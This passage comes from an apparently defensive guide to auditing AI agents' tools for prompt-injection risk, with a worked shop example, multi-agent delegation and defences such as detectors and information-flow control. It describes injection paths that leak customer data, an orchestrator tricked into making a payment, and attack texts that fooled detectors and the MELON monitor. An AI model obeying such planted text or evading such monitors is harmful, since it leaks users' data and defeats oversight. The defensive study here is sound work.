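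Companies can also have the scanner run in the background at regular intervals and report to a central service. Snyk's *Agent Supply Chain Security* explains that this service queries remote servers for their current tools, but looks up local servers in a catalogue of servers Snyk has already assessed rather than starting them. This avoids running unknown programs, but a company's own server is unlikely to be in the catalogue.

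Snyk marks servers it can't assess as "Discovery only", including remote servers that require a credential the scanner doesn't have. An auditor comparing two scans should treat these servers as unknown, even if their entries are the same in both. Skills from Claude's skill marketplace don't appear in the results.

The service scores each server from 0 to 1,000 on several kinds of risk, including untrusted content, private data and destructive capabilities. By default, it raises an issue at 600. None of the listed scores measures whether a tool can send data out, so a new outbound channel may not raise an issue, even when it completes the trifecta. The auditor has to check for O separately.

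The scanner can change between scans too. The commands in Snyk's instructions always run the latest version, so a new warning may come from a new rule rather than a change in the server. Auditors can tell which if they record the scanner's version with each result.

### Checks that fail a build

Zhang and colleagues' scanner, Agent Audit, can run as part of a build, the automatic process that assembles and tests software before release, and stop the build when a finding reaches a chosen severity. It can also compare the system with a saved baseline, so a team can see new problems without first dealing with every old one.

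That convenience is risky for a capability audit, because a new tool may be dangerous only in combination with one already in the baseline. The build should therefore check the whole session's labels, not just the new tool's.

Agent Scan also has a mode for builds. Since nobody is there to approve each local server, the user has to set `--dangerously-run-mcp-servers`, which starts every server in the configuration. Someone could propose a code change that adds a malicious server, and the build would run it before anyone reviewed the change. The scan should therefore run in a disposable container with no passwords inside.

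Developers soon ignore a check that often fails for no good reason. When Kraishan reviewed a pattern-based scanner's findings by hand, 93% of its warnings about unpinned dependencies were correct, but only 17% of those about command injection were. It is therefore reasonable to let an unpinned dependency warning stop a build, while a command injection warning needs further analysis first.

Builds run when a company changes its own code, but not when a vendor updates a remote server or someone edits a firewall rule, so the company should also run the same checks on a schedule.

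### Computing only what changed

An auditor doesn't have to recalculate everything after each change. If the program saves the closure, along with the number of preconditions each rule still lacks, it can continue from there when somebody adds a tool. For an old set of capabilities A and a new tool t,

cl(A ∪ {t}) = cl(cl(A) ∪ {t})

When a tool t is added, the program puts only t into the queue and works out what t newly makes possible. In the worst case, t triggers every remaining rule and the calculation takes as long as a full one, but most tools will affect only a few rules.

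Sometimes the change adds a rule instead of a tool. For example, posting a note gives O once staff start using a phone app that loads remote images. Spera shows that the program first has to check whether the saved closure contains all the new rule's preconditions. If it does, the program adds the rule's result and continues from there; otherwise, the closure stays the same.

Every subset of a safe set of capabilities is safe, so removing a capability can't make a safe set unsafe. If the old set was safe, any minimal unsafe set that appears after an addition must include an added capability, so the program can skip sets without one.

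Some changes that look like removals still need a new check. Deleting an approval step lets the agent act without approval, and replacing a tool adds a new version as well as removing the old one. A server that disappears from the registry and comes back also needs a new check. Bharti recorded 778 such returns, and in 43 of them the server's record had changed.

Removing a capability from an unsafe set may make the set safe, but the program has to recalculate because another tool may supply the same capability.

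The saved counts also show which additions would be dangerous. After the image fix, the support assistant has U and P, so adding O would meet the rule for data theft. Anything that supplies O needs a check before a developer connects it.

### Adding a web fetch tool to the support assistant

Before the shop has limited `query_customers` to one customer, a developer decides that the assistant should read couriers' tracking pages and adds the model provider's web fetch tool as `fetch_url`. The tool runs on the provider's machines and accepts any address the model writes.

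The shop's network policy doesn't block the tool's requests, because they come from the provider's machines. There is no MCP notice either, since the tool doesn't come from an MCP server. But the shop's build checks the tools in the assistant's code against the inventory and fails because this one isn't listed.

Like other web fetch tools, `fetch_url` gets the labels U and O, and the program adds them to the saved closure. The closure already contained U, but adding O completes the preconditions for data theft.

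| Check | Before `fetch_url` | After `fetch_url` |
|---|---|---|
| Lethal trifecta | Pass: 1 × 2 × 0 = 0 triples | Fail: 2 × 2 × 1 = 4 triples |
| Rule of Two | Fail | Fail |
| Destructive rule | Pass | Pass |

In two of the four triples, `read_ticket` supplies U. In the other two, `fetch_url` supplies both U and O. There are only two minimal unsafe sets:

- `fetch_url` and `query_customers`, which could leak any customer's details;
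- `fetch_url` and `search_wiki`, which could leak the refund limit.

Removing `read_ticket` would fix none of the problem, because an attacker could put the same instructions on a web page that the assistant opens. Someone who looked only at the triples might expect it to fix half. Removing `query_customers` would protect customers' details but not the refund limit. `fetch_url` is the only tool in both sets, so removing it would protect both.

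The developer removes `fetch_url`, and staff keep checking the tracking pages themselves. If the shop still wants the feature, the developer can write a tool that accepts only an order number. Ordinary code would find the parcel on the courier's site and return one of a few fixed statuses, such as "out for delivery". The new tool would supply neither U nor O, because the model couldn't write any part of the web address or read any text from the page.

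## Auditing agents that work with other agents

The support assistant passes the trifecta check again now that `fetch_url` is gone, but that result covers only one agent. The shop also runs a mailing agent with two tools, `read_notes` and `email_customer`. Every evening it reads the day's internal notes in a single session, then emails customers about their tickets. It can email only people who have opened a ticket.

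The notes contain customers' names, addresses and orders, so `read_notes` supplies P (private data). `email_customer` supplies O (an outbound channel). According to the mailing agent's documentation, staff write the notes, so the auditor at first doesn't mark `read_notes` as U (untrusted input).

| | Support assistant | Mailing agent | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| U | `read_ticket` | None | `read_ticket` |
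| P | `query_customers`, `search_wiki` | `read_notes` | All three |
| O | None | `email_customer` | `email_customer` |
| Lethal trifecta | Pass: 1 × 2 × 0 = 0 triples | Pass: 0 × 1 × 1 = 0 triples | Fail: 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 triples |

Each agent passes alone, but together they give an attacker a complete path:

1. The attacker opens a ticket containing instructions to look up another customer.
2. The support assistant reads the ticket, finds that customer's address with `query_customers`, and puts it in a note on the attacker's ticket.
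3. In the evening, the mailing agent reads the note and includes the address in its email to the attacker.

This works even if the mailing agent follows no planted instructions, because its job is to pass on what the notes say. The audit of the support assistant also relied on staff to read each suggested answer before replying, a step the mailing agent skips.

The attacker doesn't even need `query_customers`. The ticket could get the assistant to copy instructions for the mailing agent into the note. The mailing agent has every note from that day in its context, so it could then email other customers' details to the attacker. The shop's developers plan to limit `query_customers` to one customer in their next release, but that wouldn't stop this attack.

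### The pooled test

Two safe sets of capabilities can have an unsafe union, and Spera extends this result into a test for groups of agents. Suppose n agents have the capability sets A₁ to Aₙ, each of them safe. The group is unsafe exactly when some minimal unsafe set B satisfies

B ⊆ A₁ ∪ A₂ ∪ … ∪ Aₙ

The auditor pools everything the agents can do and looks for dangerous sets in the pool. The shop's pool has three, each made up of `read_ticket`, `email_customer` and one of the P tools.

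The proof is short because two facts about a single session also hold for a pool. Every unsafe set of capabilities contains a minimal unsafe set, and adding capabilities never makes an unsafe set safe.

Spera suggests computing the minimal unsafe sets once and comparing every new group of agents with that list. The list can be impractically long. An auditor who only needs to know whether a group is safe can instead run the closure algorithm once on the group's pooled capabilities and get the same answer.

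Testing the agents two at a time isn't enough. If one agent has only U, another only P and a third only O, every pair passes but the three together fail.

### When pooling overstates the risk

The pooled test does not account for how agents are connected. It treats the shop's two agents as a single agent with six tools, so it would flag them even if they never exchanged messages.

Direction matters too. Suppose text can pass from one agent (the sender) to another (the receiver), but never back. There are six ways to split the three legs between them:

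| Sender has | Receiver has | Can an attacker get the data? |
|---|---|---|
| U and P | O | Yes, if the receiver sends out what it gets from the sender |
| U | P and O | Yes, because the attacker's instructions can reach the receiver |
| P | U and O | Yes, if the sender passes on private data in its normal work |
| U and O | P | No, because the data stays with the receiver |
| P and O | U | No, because the attacker's text never reaches the sender |
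| O | U and P | No, because the receiver has no way to send the data out |

The pooled test flags all six, so half of its warnings here would be false alarms. But the auditor should be slow to dismiss a warning, because few links run only one way. An agent that delegates a task usually gets a result back, even if the system diagram has only one arrow. Error messages can also carry text back.

A fixed message format can break a path between agents, as it can between sessions. For example, if one agent can send another only an order number and one of five complaint types, the message has no room for an attacker's instructions.

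A hijacked sender could still leak data by encoding it in its choice of complaint type. Each choice among five types carries about 2.3 bits (log₂ 5), so a ten-digit phone number (about 33 bits) would take at least 15 messages. The attacker would also need some way to see the choices. This leak is tolerable for most data, but not for a password that gives access to everything else.

### When pooling understates the risk

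The test covers only the agents the auditor puts in the pool. An auditor who groups agents by who delegates to whom would leave out the mailing agent, because the support assistant never calls it and the two are linked only by the notes they both use.

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues call this sort of indirect connection "substrate coupling" in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), a report for the Australian government. Shared files, memories and tickets can create it. To find such links, the auditor takes each place an agent can write to and searches the other agents' inventories for tools that read it. Because two inventories may use different names for the same place, such as "ticket comments" and "helpdesk notes", the auditor should also write a marker with one agent's tool and check whether any other agent's tools return it.

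Once the links are on paper, the auditor can pass labels along them:

1. If an agent with U can write to a shared place, mark every tool that reads from that place U.
2. If an agent with P can write there, mark those same tools P.
3. If an agent with O can read from a shared place, mark every tool that writes to it O.
4. Repeat until no label changes, then check each agent for the trifecta.

At the shop, `read_notes` becomes U because a customer's ticket can influence what the support assistant writes. `post_internal_note` becomes O because the mailing agent can send its contents to a customer. Each agent now fails the audit even when checked alone. Of the six splits in the table above, this method flags the three dangerous ones and no others.

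In a large company, where almost every agent reads the same chat or ticket system, the method is more useful than pooling. A pool of all those agents would nearly always fail the audit, so the auditor would learn nothing.

Pooling is still worth doing because it can find abilities that no agent has alone. For example, the shop's reporting agent could run any code because it could save files and run scripts. If the shop split those two tools between two agents, the closure of the pool would still include the ability to run any code, but passing U, P and O along the links would miss it.

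### How delegation loses a limit

An agent can also hand another agent more power than the user intended. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, give an invented case. It involves an orchestrator, which is an agent that divides up a task and gives parts of it to sub-agents:

1. A user asks the orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox.
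2. The orchestrator reads a message that contains an attacker's text.
3. The text asks for a payment.
4. The orchestrator passes this request to a finance sub-agent, but doesn't pass on the restriction that the task is read-only.
5. The sub-agent's payment tool receives a valid credential and makes the payment.
6. The payment service checks the credential, but can't tell that an email prompted the payment or that the user asked only for a summary.

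This is a confused deputy problem with an extra agent in the middle, and the failure happens at step 4. The user's limit was stated only in an ordinary-language request, which an orchestrator often shortens or rewrites before passing it on. The sub-agent's credential may then identify the software it runs in, but not the user or the task.

Separate audits could easily miss a dangerous combination that is split between agents. The orchestrator can read the inbox but can't pay anyone, so it passes the destructive rule, which flags U together with an irreversible change. The finance sub-agent can pay, but it has no tool that reads a stranger's text, so it passes too. Audited as one system, they fail the rule because they have both capabilities.

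Surapani and colleagues recommend keeping two graphs, one showing who gave authority to whom and the other showing where information came from. In this case, the authority graph would show that the user gave permission only to read, and the information graph would show that the payment request came from an email. A program outside the model would need both facts to refuse the payment.

Common software for building agents doesn't include such a program by default. For *Delegation Without Trust*, Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) ran a test agent in LangGraph and inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen. None of the three frameworks narrows an agent's authority when it delegates, so developers have to add that themselves. MCP's July 2026 authorization rules tie each access token to one server, but they don't narrow authority from one agent to the next.

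Dantuluri and Sundi also built a broker that issues a new, short-lived token for each delegation, valid only for that sub-agent and sub-task. In 2,000 random scenarios, a hijacked sub-agent with a copy of its parent's credential could take all 8,100 possible actions. With the broker, it could take 1.5 on average. The researchers work for a company that sells this kind of product, and the gap is this large mostly because they simulated a large environment. The finding about defaults is more useful to an auditor, who should assume that a sub-agent holds all of its parent's credentials unless the code or a test shows otherwise.

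### What shrinking authority and forbidden pairs can guarantee

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proves two results about a gateway that checks every tool call in a chain of agents. Each agent has a scope with four parts: the resources it may use (R), the types of action it may take (A), the classes of data it may handle (D), and the pairs of actions that it may not combine (X). When an agent with scope S₁ delegates to one whose role has scope S₂, the gateway computes the new scope as

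S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The sub-agent keeps only the permissions that appear in both scopes and must follow every prohibition in either. In the invoice case, the orchestrator's scope would include reading but not paying, so the finance sub-agent couldn't pay during that task, even if the orchestrator told it to.

Each agent in the chain also inherits a running total of the risk its predecessors have used up. Muruaga proves that under these rules no agent can reach more resources than the one above it. But an agent may reach just as many, so a long chain isn't necessarily safe.

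The other result concerns forbidden pairs. Suppose each harm on a list requires at least two types of action, such as reading a private record and sending an external message, and X includes at least one pair of the required types for each harm. Then no sequence of permitted actions can cause any of those harms, because the agent would have to complete a forbidden pair, and the gateway would refuse the later action once the earlier one was in the session's history. The gateway must check requests one at a time, since two simultaneous requests might otherwise both pass.

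The gateway's guarantee depends on the list of forbidden pairs being complete. Muruaga tested the gateway on 544 data-theft cases from InjecAgent, a public benchmark of attacks on agents with tools, and it blocked all of them. After Muruaga removed a single pair from the list, 39.9% succeeded. The benchmark also has 510 cases of direct harm, and 60.4% of those succeeded even with the full list, because a single permitted action was enough to cause the harm.

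The gateway also prevents agents from completing some legitimate tasks. In AgentDojo, the benchmark Alhindi used, the share of user tasks that agents completed fell by 8.6 percentage points when a simulated person could approve some of the blocked actions, and by 13.9 points when nobody could.

Neither proof would protect the shop. The support assistant doesn't delegate to the mailing agent, so there is no chain along which authority could shrink. The two agents also run in separate sessions, each with its own history. Muruaga acknowledges that an attack split across sessions gets through, and one did in the tests. Even within the mailing agent's session, a ban on reading notes and then sending email might not apply, because the gateway lifts such a ban when the declared task requires both actions.

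### Why a sub-agent's report can be untrusted input

A sub-agent's result can contain anything the sub-agent has read, even though it may look like the system's own text. The result should therefore get the U label if an outsider could have written any of what the sub-agent read, even when a strong model is in charge.

In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) planted forged records among genuine files and had agents answer questions using the files. A careful reader could spot each forgery because it was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a reference line that every genuine record had. In Claude Code, Opus 5 gave the forged answer to one of 180 questions when it read the files itself, and to 75 of the same 180 when it delegated the reading to a weaker model, Haiku 4.5. It gave no forged answers when it delegated the reading to another copy of Opus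 5.

How the text arrived also mattered. Wang and Mannby delivered the same forged report either as a sub-agent's tool result or as a message from a peer (an agent of equal standing). The receiving models adopted it in 102 of 120 cases (85%) as a tool result and in 18 of 39 (46%) as a peer message. With only 39 trials, the true rate for peer messages could be anywhere from about 32% to 61%, still clearly below 85%. Wang and Mannby caution that the delivery route explains only about half of the apparent gap. An auditor still shouldn't treat peer messages as safe, since 46% is a high rate.

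Part of the problem is that summaries leave out relevant details. When Opus 5 opened the forged file itself, it noticed the missing reference line in all 180 runs, but Haiku's reports mentioned it in only 96. Opus 5 still gave the forged answer in 21 of those 96 runs.

These were wrong answers, not stolen data, and the agents resisted explicit planted instructions in every setup the researchers tried. The results still matter for an audit because an agent that acts on false information can cause harm, for example by refunding an order that a forged record lists as returned. In a smaller test, a verifier that required the sub-agent to quote the original record cut the errors from 15 in 40 to 3 in 40, and a verifier told only that the files might be unreliable cut them to 1 in 40. Both verifiers are worth adding, but they rely on instructions to a model, so the U label stays.

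### The software between protocols

Agents often communicate through different protocols, with a program called a bridge carrying data from one to the other. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition*, examined five protocols, including MCP and Agent-to-Agent (A2A), which agents use to delegate tasks. Their system, AgentThread, works in four steps:

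1. It extracts rules from each protocol's documents, with a link back to the source text.
2. It turns them into a model in TLA+, a language for describing every state that a system can be in.
3. A program called a model checker searches for a series of steps that breaks a security requirement.
4. Where possible, the researchers replay those steps on real software.

One study found 35 problems within single protocols. It then used eight models that each join two protocols, or two copies of one protocol, through a bridge. Across these models, 30 of the 43 security requirements that span the boundary between the joined protocols failed.

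The model joining MCP and A2A failed seven of its nine requirements. In one sequence, an attacker's text arrives in an MCP tool result, and the bridge between the protocols passes it to an A2A agent. A later agent then gains more authority than anyone granted it. Neither protocol's log records the whole sequence, because the bridge is outside both protocols.

The figure of 30 out of 43 doesn't measure how often real systems fail. Zheng and colleagues wrote the requirements themselves, and many of them appear in no protocol, so a failure may be a missing safeguard rather than a broken rule. The models cover sequences of at most 12 operations and never join more than two protocols. For six of the eight combinations, the evidence comes only from the model. The paper cites the November 2025 version of MCP, which predates the July revision.

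The finding that probably matters more to an auditor is that none of the protocols makes anyone responsible for the security of the bridge. The only security control that a protocol both assigned and enforced was an identity check in the Agent Network Protocol, and knowing who sent a message doesn't make its contents safe. A bridge should therefore have its own entry in the inventory, listing its credentials, everything it can read and write, and the name of its maintainer.

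### Agents that belong to other organisations

The auditor can't build an inventory for an agent that another company runs. Reid and colleagues point out that the agent's design, settings and current state are hidden from the company on the other side. This is becoming a practical problem. Pactum's agents, for example, already negotiate with Walmart's suppliers, although the suppliers still use human negotiators.

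It is safest to run the pooled test as if the outside agent had every capability. The pool then fails whenever the company's own agent has private data, so the result depends entirely on what can pass between the two agents. In the inventory, the connection gets the labels U and O, like a remote server whose operator the company doesn't trust. An agent that negotiates with a supplier's agent therefore already has two parts of the trifecta, and it shouldn't also be able to read customer records or the highest price the company would pay.

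If the agent needs private data, it can work with placeholders. Reid and colleagues describe a design in which the agent writes a tag such as `<CUSTOMER_ID>`, and separate software inserts the real value only into fields the recipient is allowed to see. The model never has the value, so an attacker can't trick the model into revealing it.

Organisations that deal with each other regularly can agree on more safeguards. The report's suggestions include message formats enforced by a shared platform, tests of both sides' agents in a common sandbox, and tags that follow each piece of data between agents and record where it came from. Companies can also sign the logs of their own agents' actions. A signature doesn't prove that an action happened, but it lets others detect whether the company later changed the log. These measures all depend on the other side's cooperation. Reid and colleagues offer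 a framework for choosing them but don't measure how well they work.

Mistakes across this boundary are also harder to undo. In one of the report's examples, a buyer authorises its agent to spend $20,000 by mistake, then corrects the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit, and the buyer can't cancel the deal alone. An auditor can test for this by lowering a limit partway through a trial negotiation and checking whether the next purchase fails.

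New connections can also appear while an agent is running. Reid and colleagues cite a demonstration by Zenity Labs in which a prompt injection got an agent to set up a new chat integration and then accept messages from an attacker's bot over Telegram. Any tool that can add an integration or accept a new address from another agent can create connections that are missing from the inventory, so the company should restrict such tools to an approved list of destinations.

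### Separating the mailing agent from the notes

Every version of the attack on the shop uses `read_ticket`, `post_internal_note`, `read_notes` and `email_customer`. The mailing agent can work without `read_notes`, but the shop needs the other three.

The developers replace `read_notes` with `read_status`. When staff close a ticket, they choose one of six statuses, such as "refund sent". Ordinary code then starts a new session of the mailing agent for that ticket, gives it the order number and the status, and fixes the recipient's address. The agent still words the email. `read_status` supplies neither U nor P, because no outsider can write what it returns and the recipient is entitled to know it. The emails can no longer include some details, such as why a refund took three weeks.

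The auditor uses the support assistant's tool to post a note containing a marker, closes the dummy ticket, and searches everything the mailing agent receives, but doesn't find the marker.

| Check | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled test | Fail: 1 × 3 × 1 = 3 triples | Fail: 1 × 2 × 1 = 2 triples |
| Trifecta in each agent, with labels passed along links | Fail: both agents | Pass: both agents |

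The pool still fails because the shop as a whole reads tickets, holds private data and sends email. The auditor closes the finding anyway because no text from the support assistant reaches the mailing agent, and records that reason. The shop's build now fails if a developer gives the mailing agent any tool that reads notes or tickets.

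## What an audit of capabilities cannot see

The one finding still open in the shop's audit is that a hurried staff member might send a customer a suggested answer containing someone else's address. An auditor can't use the inventory to tell that suggestion from a proper one, because the support assistant writes both with the same tools and credentials and only the text differs.

A capability audit examines what a system can do, not what passes through it, which leaves four gaps. The audit can partly address each gap, but some of the remaining problems can only be found by inspecting what an agent reads, writes and does.

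### Harm without the full combination

An attacker can do harm through an agent that has only one or two parts of the trifecta. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an email that tells an agent to produce an empty summary of the user's inbox. The agent sends and changes nothing, but the user misses their messages. At the shop, a ticket could lead the assistant to write that the courier had confirmed a loss, and staff might then refund a parcel that had arrived.

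With no attacker involved, an agent that can delete database records may still delete the wrong ones because it misunderstood a request. Costa and colleagues point out that models make unnecessary tool calls even when all their data is trustworthy.

Restricting a tool limits the damage an agent can do with it, whatever the cause. For example, a database login that can't delete records protects them from both hijacked and confused agents. An auditor can therefore report every tool capable of irreversible damage, even in a session with no untrusted input.

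Listing an agent's capabilities doesn't help with false answers, since any agent can give one. The auditor can instead list the decisions that people make based on the agent's answers, and recommend checking the expensive ones against the original record. For example, someone would check the courier's tracking page before paying for a lost parcel.

### Permitted actions with harmful content

The capability inventory is the same whether an email to an approved recipient is a proper reply or a leak. Actions inside the system are ambiguous too. Li and colleagues note that an agent may delete a file because its user asked or because it followed instructions in a poisoned document, and a log of the deletion alone won't show which.

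In *DelegateGuard*, Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues (2026) prove that this gap is unavoidable for a whole class of controls. Their program runs outside the model and checks every action's actor, purpose, type of data, operation and destination, but it doesn't read the content.

Suppose a program decides which actions an agent may take, and its decisions don't depend on the text of the agent's comments. If it lets the agent post a harmless comment on a public code repository, it must also allow a comment that contains a secret, provided everything else about the action is the same. Anyone can then read the secret. A capability audit doesn't examine content either, so it can't distinguish between the two comments.

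The DelegateGuard evaluation covered five office workflows, with 45 attacked runs for each defence. Without a defence, 73% of the runs leaked data. DelegateGuard reduced this to 20%, and all the remaining leaks came from the code-review workflow, where the agent's approved destination was a public comment.

An auditor can often recommend a narrower channel. The shop's mailing agent now receives one of six statuses instead of a free-text note, so the message can't include another customer's address. A code-review agent can't be restricted this way because its comments have to be free text. The inventory still shows which free-text channels outsiders can read, and therefore where someone needs to inspect the content.

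### Findings without a likelihood

Many useful agents have all three parts of the trifecta. An email assistant reads strangers' messages, can access private correspondence and sends replies, and removing any of these would make it much less useful. If a company has 50 such agents, the trifecta check flags them all but doesn't show which one an attacker is most likely to hijack.

The likelihood that an attack succeeds depends heavily on the model, as the attacks on assembled tool chains showed. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found the same with newer models. With identical tools and the same 949 attack cases, GPT-4.1 carried out the attacker's task in 36.1% of cases, Claude Fable 5 in 1.5% and GPT-5.5 in none.

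A model can have a low attack success rate without being resistant to attacks. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's rate was only 2.1%, but it completed just 28% of ordinary tasks, so it may have been too weak to do what the attacker wanted. No attack on GPT-5.5 succeeded, but that result is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.4%, or four successes in 1,000 tickets. Peters-Gill and colleagues cite a large public competition in which attackers who adapted their methods had some success against every frontier model tested.

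A finding describes what an attacker could gain, which is worth knowing separately from the odds that an attack succeeds. A company can use both to decide what to fix first. But the odds change with every new model and attack, so a low success rate is a reason to postpone a fix, not to close the finding. If every customer's medical records could be stolen, even postponing the fix is hard to justify.

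### Capabilities created during use

Some agents write their own tools. In *AGENTLENS*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked Aider, a coding agent, to write a function that downloads documentation. Aider wrote one that opens any web address, including addresses inside a company's network, and saved it to the project's repository. An inventory made before that session could not have listed the function.

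Other dangers appear only when data moves between existing tools. In *MCP Pitfall Lab*, Hao and Tan (2026) built an inventory of each tool's description, accepted inputs and validation. The inventory was enough to detect four of their six types of developer mistake, with an F1 score of 0.727. (F1 combines misses and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) They needed records of actual runs to detect the other two types, which were forwarding a tool's output to another tool without checks and letting text inside an image control a tool call.

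The audit can account for new code as long as that code stays on the agent's machine. The code can't do more than its account and network connection allow, so an auditor who labels the code-running tool by those limits covers every program the agent might write there.

An audit that covers only the agent's machine fails once the code leaves it. If a developer merges a function written by Aider into a product, the function may run on a server with different passwords and connections. The auditor should therefore treat the repository as a link between the agent and every system that runs its code. The company can break that link by having someone review the code before merging it.

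### Injection detectors

An injection detector is a classifier that inspects text entering or leaving a model and blocks whatever looks like an attack. Most are small language models trained on harmless text and known injections. They are easy to add to an existing agent, and unlike an audit, they examine the text itself.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks on four detectors and eight other defences. In its automated search, a language model wrote variations on an attack, a program scored each one against the protected agent, and the best became the starting point for the next round. The search had access to each detector's verdict and confidence score. It got past three of the detectors (Protect AI, PromptGuard and Google's Model Armor) more than 90% of the time, and past PIGuard 71%.

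One successful attack text claimed that a new company policy required anyone who rescheduled a calendar event to log the change by deleting file 13. It reads like an ordinary office notice, and a detector could not recognise it as an attack without information about the company's real policies. A detector strict enough to block it would probably block many real notices too.

MELON, another of the defences, monitors the agent's behaviour by running it twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a request to summarise the tool results. If the agent makes the same tool calls again, they probably came from instructions in those results. The search beat MELON 76% of the time without information about how the defence worked, and 95% of the time with it. One successful text instructed the model to ignore the planted instructions if its task was to write a summary, so the agent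 didn't repeat the tool calls in the second run.

A real attacker usually can't see a detector's confidence score, so the automated results may overstate the danger. But more than 500 people also competed to break the defences, and they succeeded in every scenario, even with limited feedback. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded in 69% and the human attackers collectively in all of them.

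Models have since become harder to attack. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) cites an OpenAI report that GPT-5.6 Sol had a sixth as many prompt-injection failures as a production model from four months earlier. But Shim and colleagues also found ways to extract private data without injecting any instructions.

In one attack, an outsider asks a personal agent to tidy a shared page that mixes true and invented facts about its user. The entries the agent refuses to delete reveal which facts are true. In another, the outsider leaves a blank section for the agent's "professional notes", and the agent fills it with private information because the request seems like ordinary teamwork.

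The researchers tested their attacks against a defence that tells the model to follow fixed steps to check identity and consent whenever someone requests information. The attacks leaked between 43.8% and 75.6% of the private items, compared with 1.9–3.0% for the attacks the defence was designed for. The model had to decide whether the steps applied based on a conversation that the attacker was partly writing.

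Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for stopping unsophisticated attacks, but an attacker can keep trying. Even if a detector stopped 99% of attempts, someone who sent 100 tickets would have a 63% chance of getting at least one through, assuming the attempts were independent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63). An auditor can note a detector beside a finding, but the detector isn't a good enough reason to close the finding.

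### Information-flow control

In information-flow control, a program outside the model labels each piece of data, carries the labels along as the agent uses the data, and blocks tool calls that would break a rule. This doesn't require anyone to recognise an attack. When the labels mark untrusted influence, the method is also called taint tracking.

FIDES, a system that Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, uses two labels:

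- Integrity: the data is either trusted or untrusted. Anything derived from several sources is untrusted if any of them is.
- Confidentiality: the label lists who may read the data. Anything derived from several sources may go only to people on every list.

For example, if A, B and C may read one document, and B, C and D may read another, a summary of both may go only to

{A, B, C} ∩ {B, C, D} = {B, C}

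FIDES then applies two main rules. The agent may take a consequential action, such as making a payment, only if trusted data led to the decision. It may send data only if every recipient is allowed to read it. Unlike an inventory, the second rule can distinguish between two emails to the same approved address if one contains data that the recipient isn't allowed to read.

The main difficulty is that nobody can reliably tell which parts of the context influenced a model's output. The safe assumption is that they all did, so a single email from a stranger makes everything the model does afterwards untrusted. This is called over-tainting, and it can stop an agent from doing much of its work.

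FIDES reduces over-tainting by keeping untrusted text away from the main model. Suppose a user asks the agent to check their email for a meeting request and add any meeting to the calendar:

1. The agent fetches the email. FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
2. The main model has a second model, which has no tools, read the variable and answer whether it contains a meeting request. The answer can only be yes or no.
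3. The main model sees the answer, which is too short to carry an attacker's instructions.
4. If the answer is yes, the second model copies the meeting details into another variable, and the main model passes that variable to the calendar tool without reading it.

An attacker could still put a false meeting in the calendar, but couldn't make the agent forward the inbox.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on the AgentDojo benchmark with GPT-4o, leaving out the yes-or-no restriction because few of the tasks needed it. They counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its rules switched off, and none with the rules on. They didn't count attacks that only changed the text of an answer, so the result of zero doesn't rule out false summaries.

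The protection was expensive. This table shows the percentage of ordinary tasks that each version completed when nobody was attacking it:

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

The middle column shows how damaging over-tainting can be. Travel was an exception because the rules allowed many travel tools to run after the agent had read untrusted text. FIDES did badly there because GPT-4o often misused the variables. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES's travel score rose from 41% to 68%. Both models are now old, so the performance loss may be smaller today.

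CaMeL, a similar system from 2025, makes the main model write its whole plan as a short program before any tool returns data. An attacker's text can influence which planned branch the program takes, but it can't add a step. Peters-Gill and colleagues found that this protection can fail when agents delegate to one another, even if each agent uses CaMeL.

In their demonstration, a user asks for a summary of job applicants to be posted on Slack. One agent reads the applicants' records from a database that contains an attacker's instruction. The orchestrator never shows this text to its own planning model, but it pastes the summary into its request to a notification agent. That agent treats the whole request as trusted and writes a plan that also emails the applicants' details to the attacker.

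Their successor, multi-CaMeL, sends the request and the data separately. The receiving agent's planning model gets only the request, and the data stays in variables. Across five models, attacks succeeded in an average of 12.9% of cases without protection, 0.2% when each agent used CaMeL on its own, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL.

On a separate benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points, and multi-CaMeL lowered it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points. Most failures happened because an agent that plans everything in advance can't add a step when a result requires one. Stronger models seem to anticipate more of what they'll need, but a request such as "do whatever this email asks" will always be a problem.

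The researchers tested Multi-CaMeL with its rules about data switched off. Its zero result therefore shows that attackers couldn't add steps to a plan, but it doesn't show that a planned email contained only what it should. The design covers only agents that call one another directly, so it wouldn't have covered the shop's original mailing agent, which received the attacker's text through shared notes.

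Labels can also miss indirect influence. Suppose an agent emails a supplier only when the company's bank balance is above a certain amount. Even if the email doesn't mention the balance, the supplier learns something about it from receiving the email. FIDES doesn't block this kind of leak. *Ghost in the Agent* (Cai and Wen, 2026) presents NeuroTaint, which tracks whether data has influenced a decision, even after the agent has reworded the data or saved it to memory. NeuroTaint detected more flows than FIDES across 400 scenarios the researchers assembled. It works offline, so it can help explain a leak or find one in testing but can't stop one as it happens.

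Existing methods also add so much running time that they are hard to use in agents that must respond quickly, according to the survey *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026).

### Testing suspected risks by running the agent

AgentLens, which Lv and colleagues built, tests whether a suspected danger is real before anyone deploys the agent. It works in five steps:

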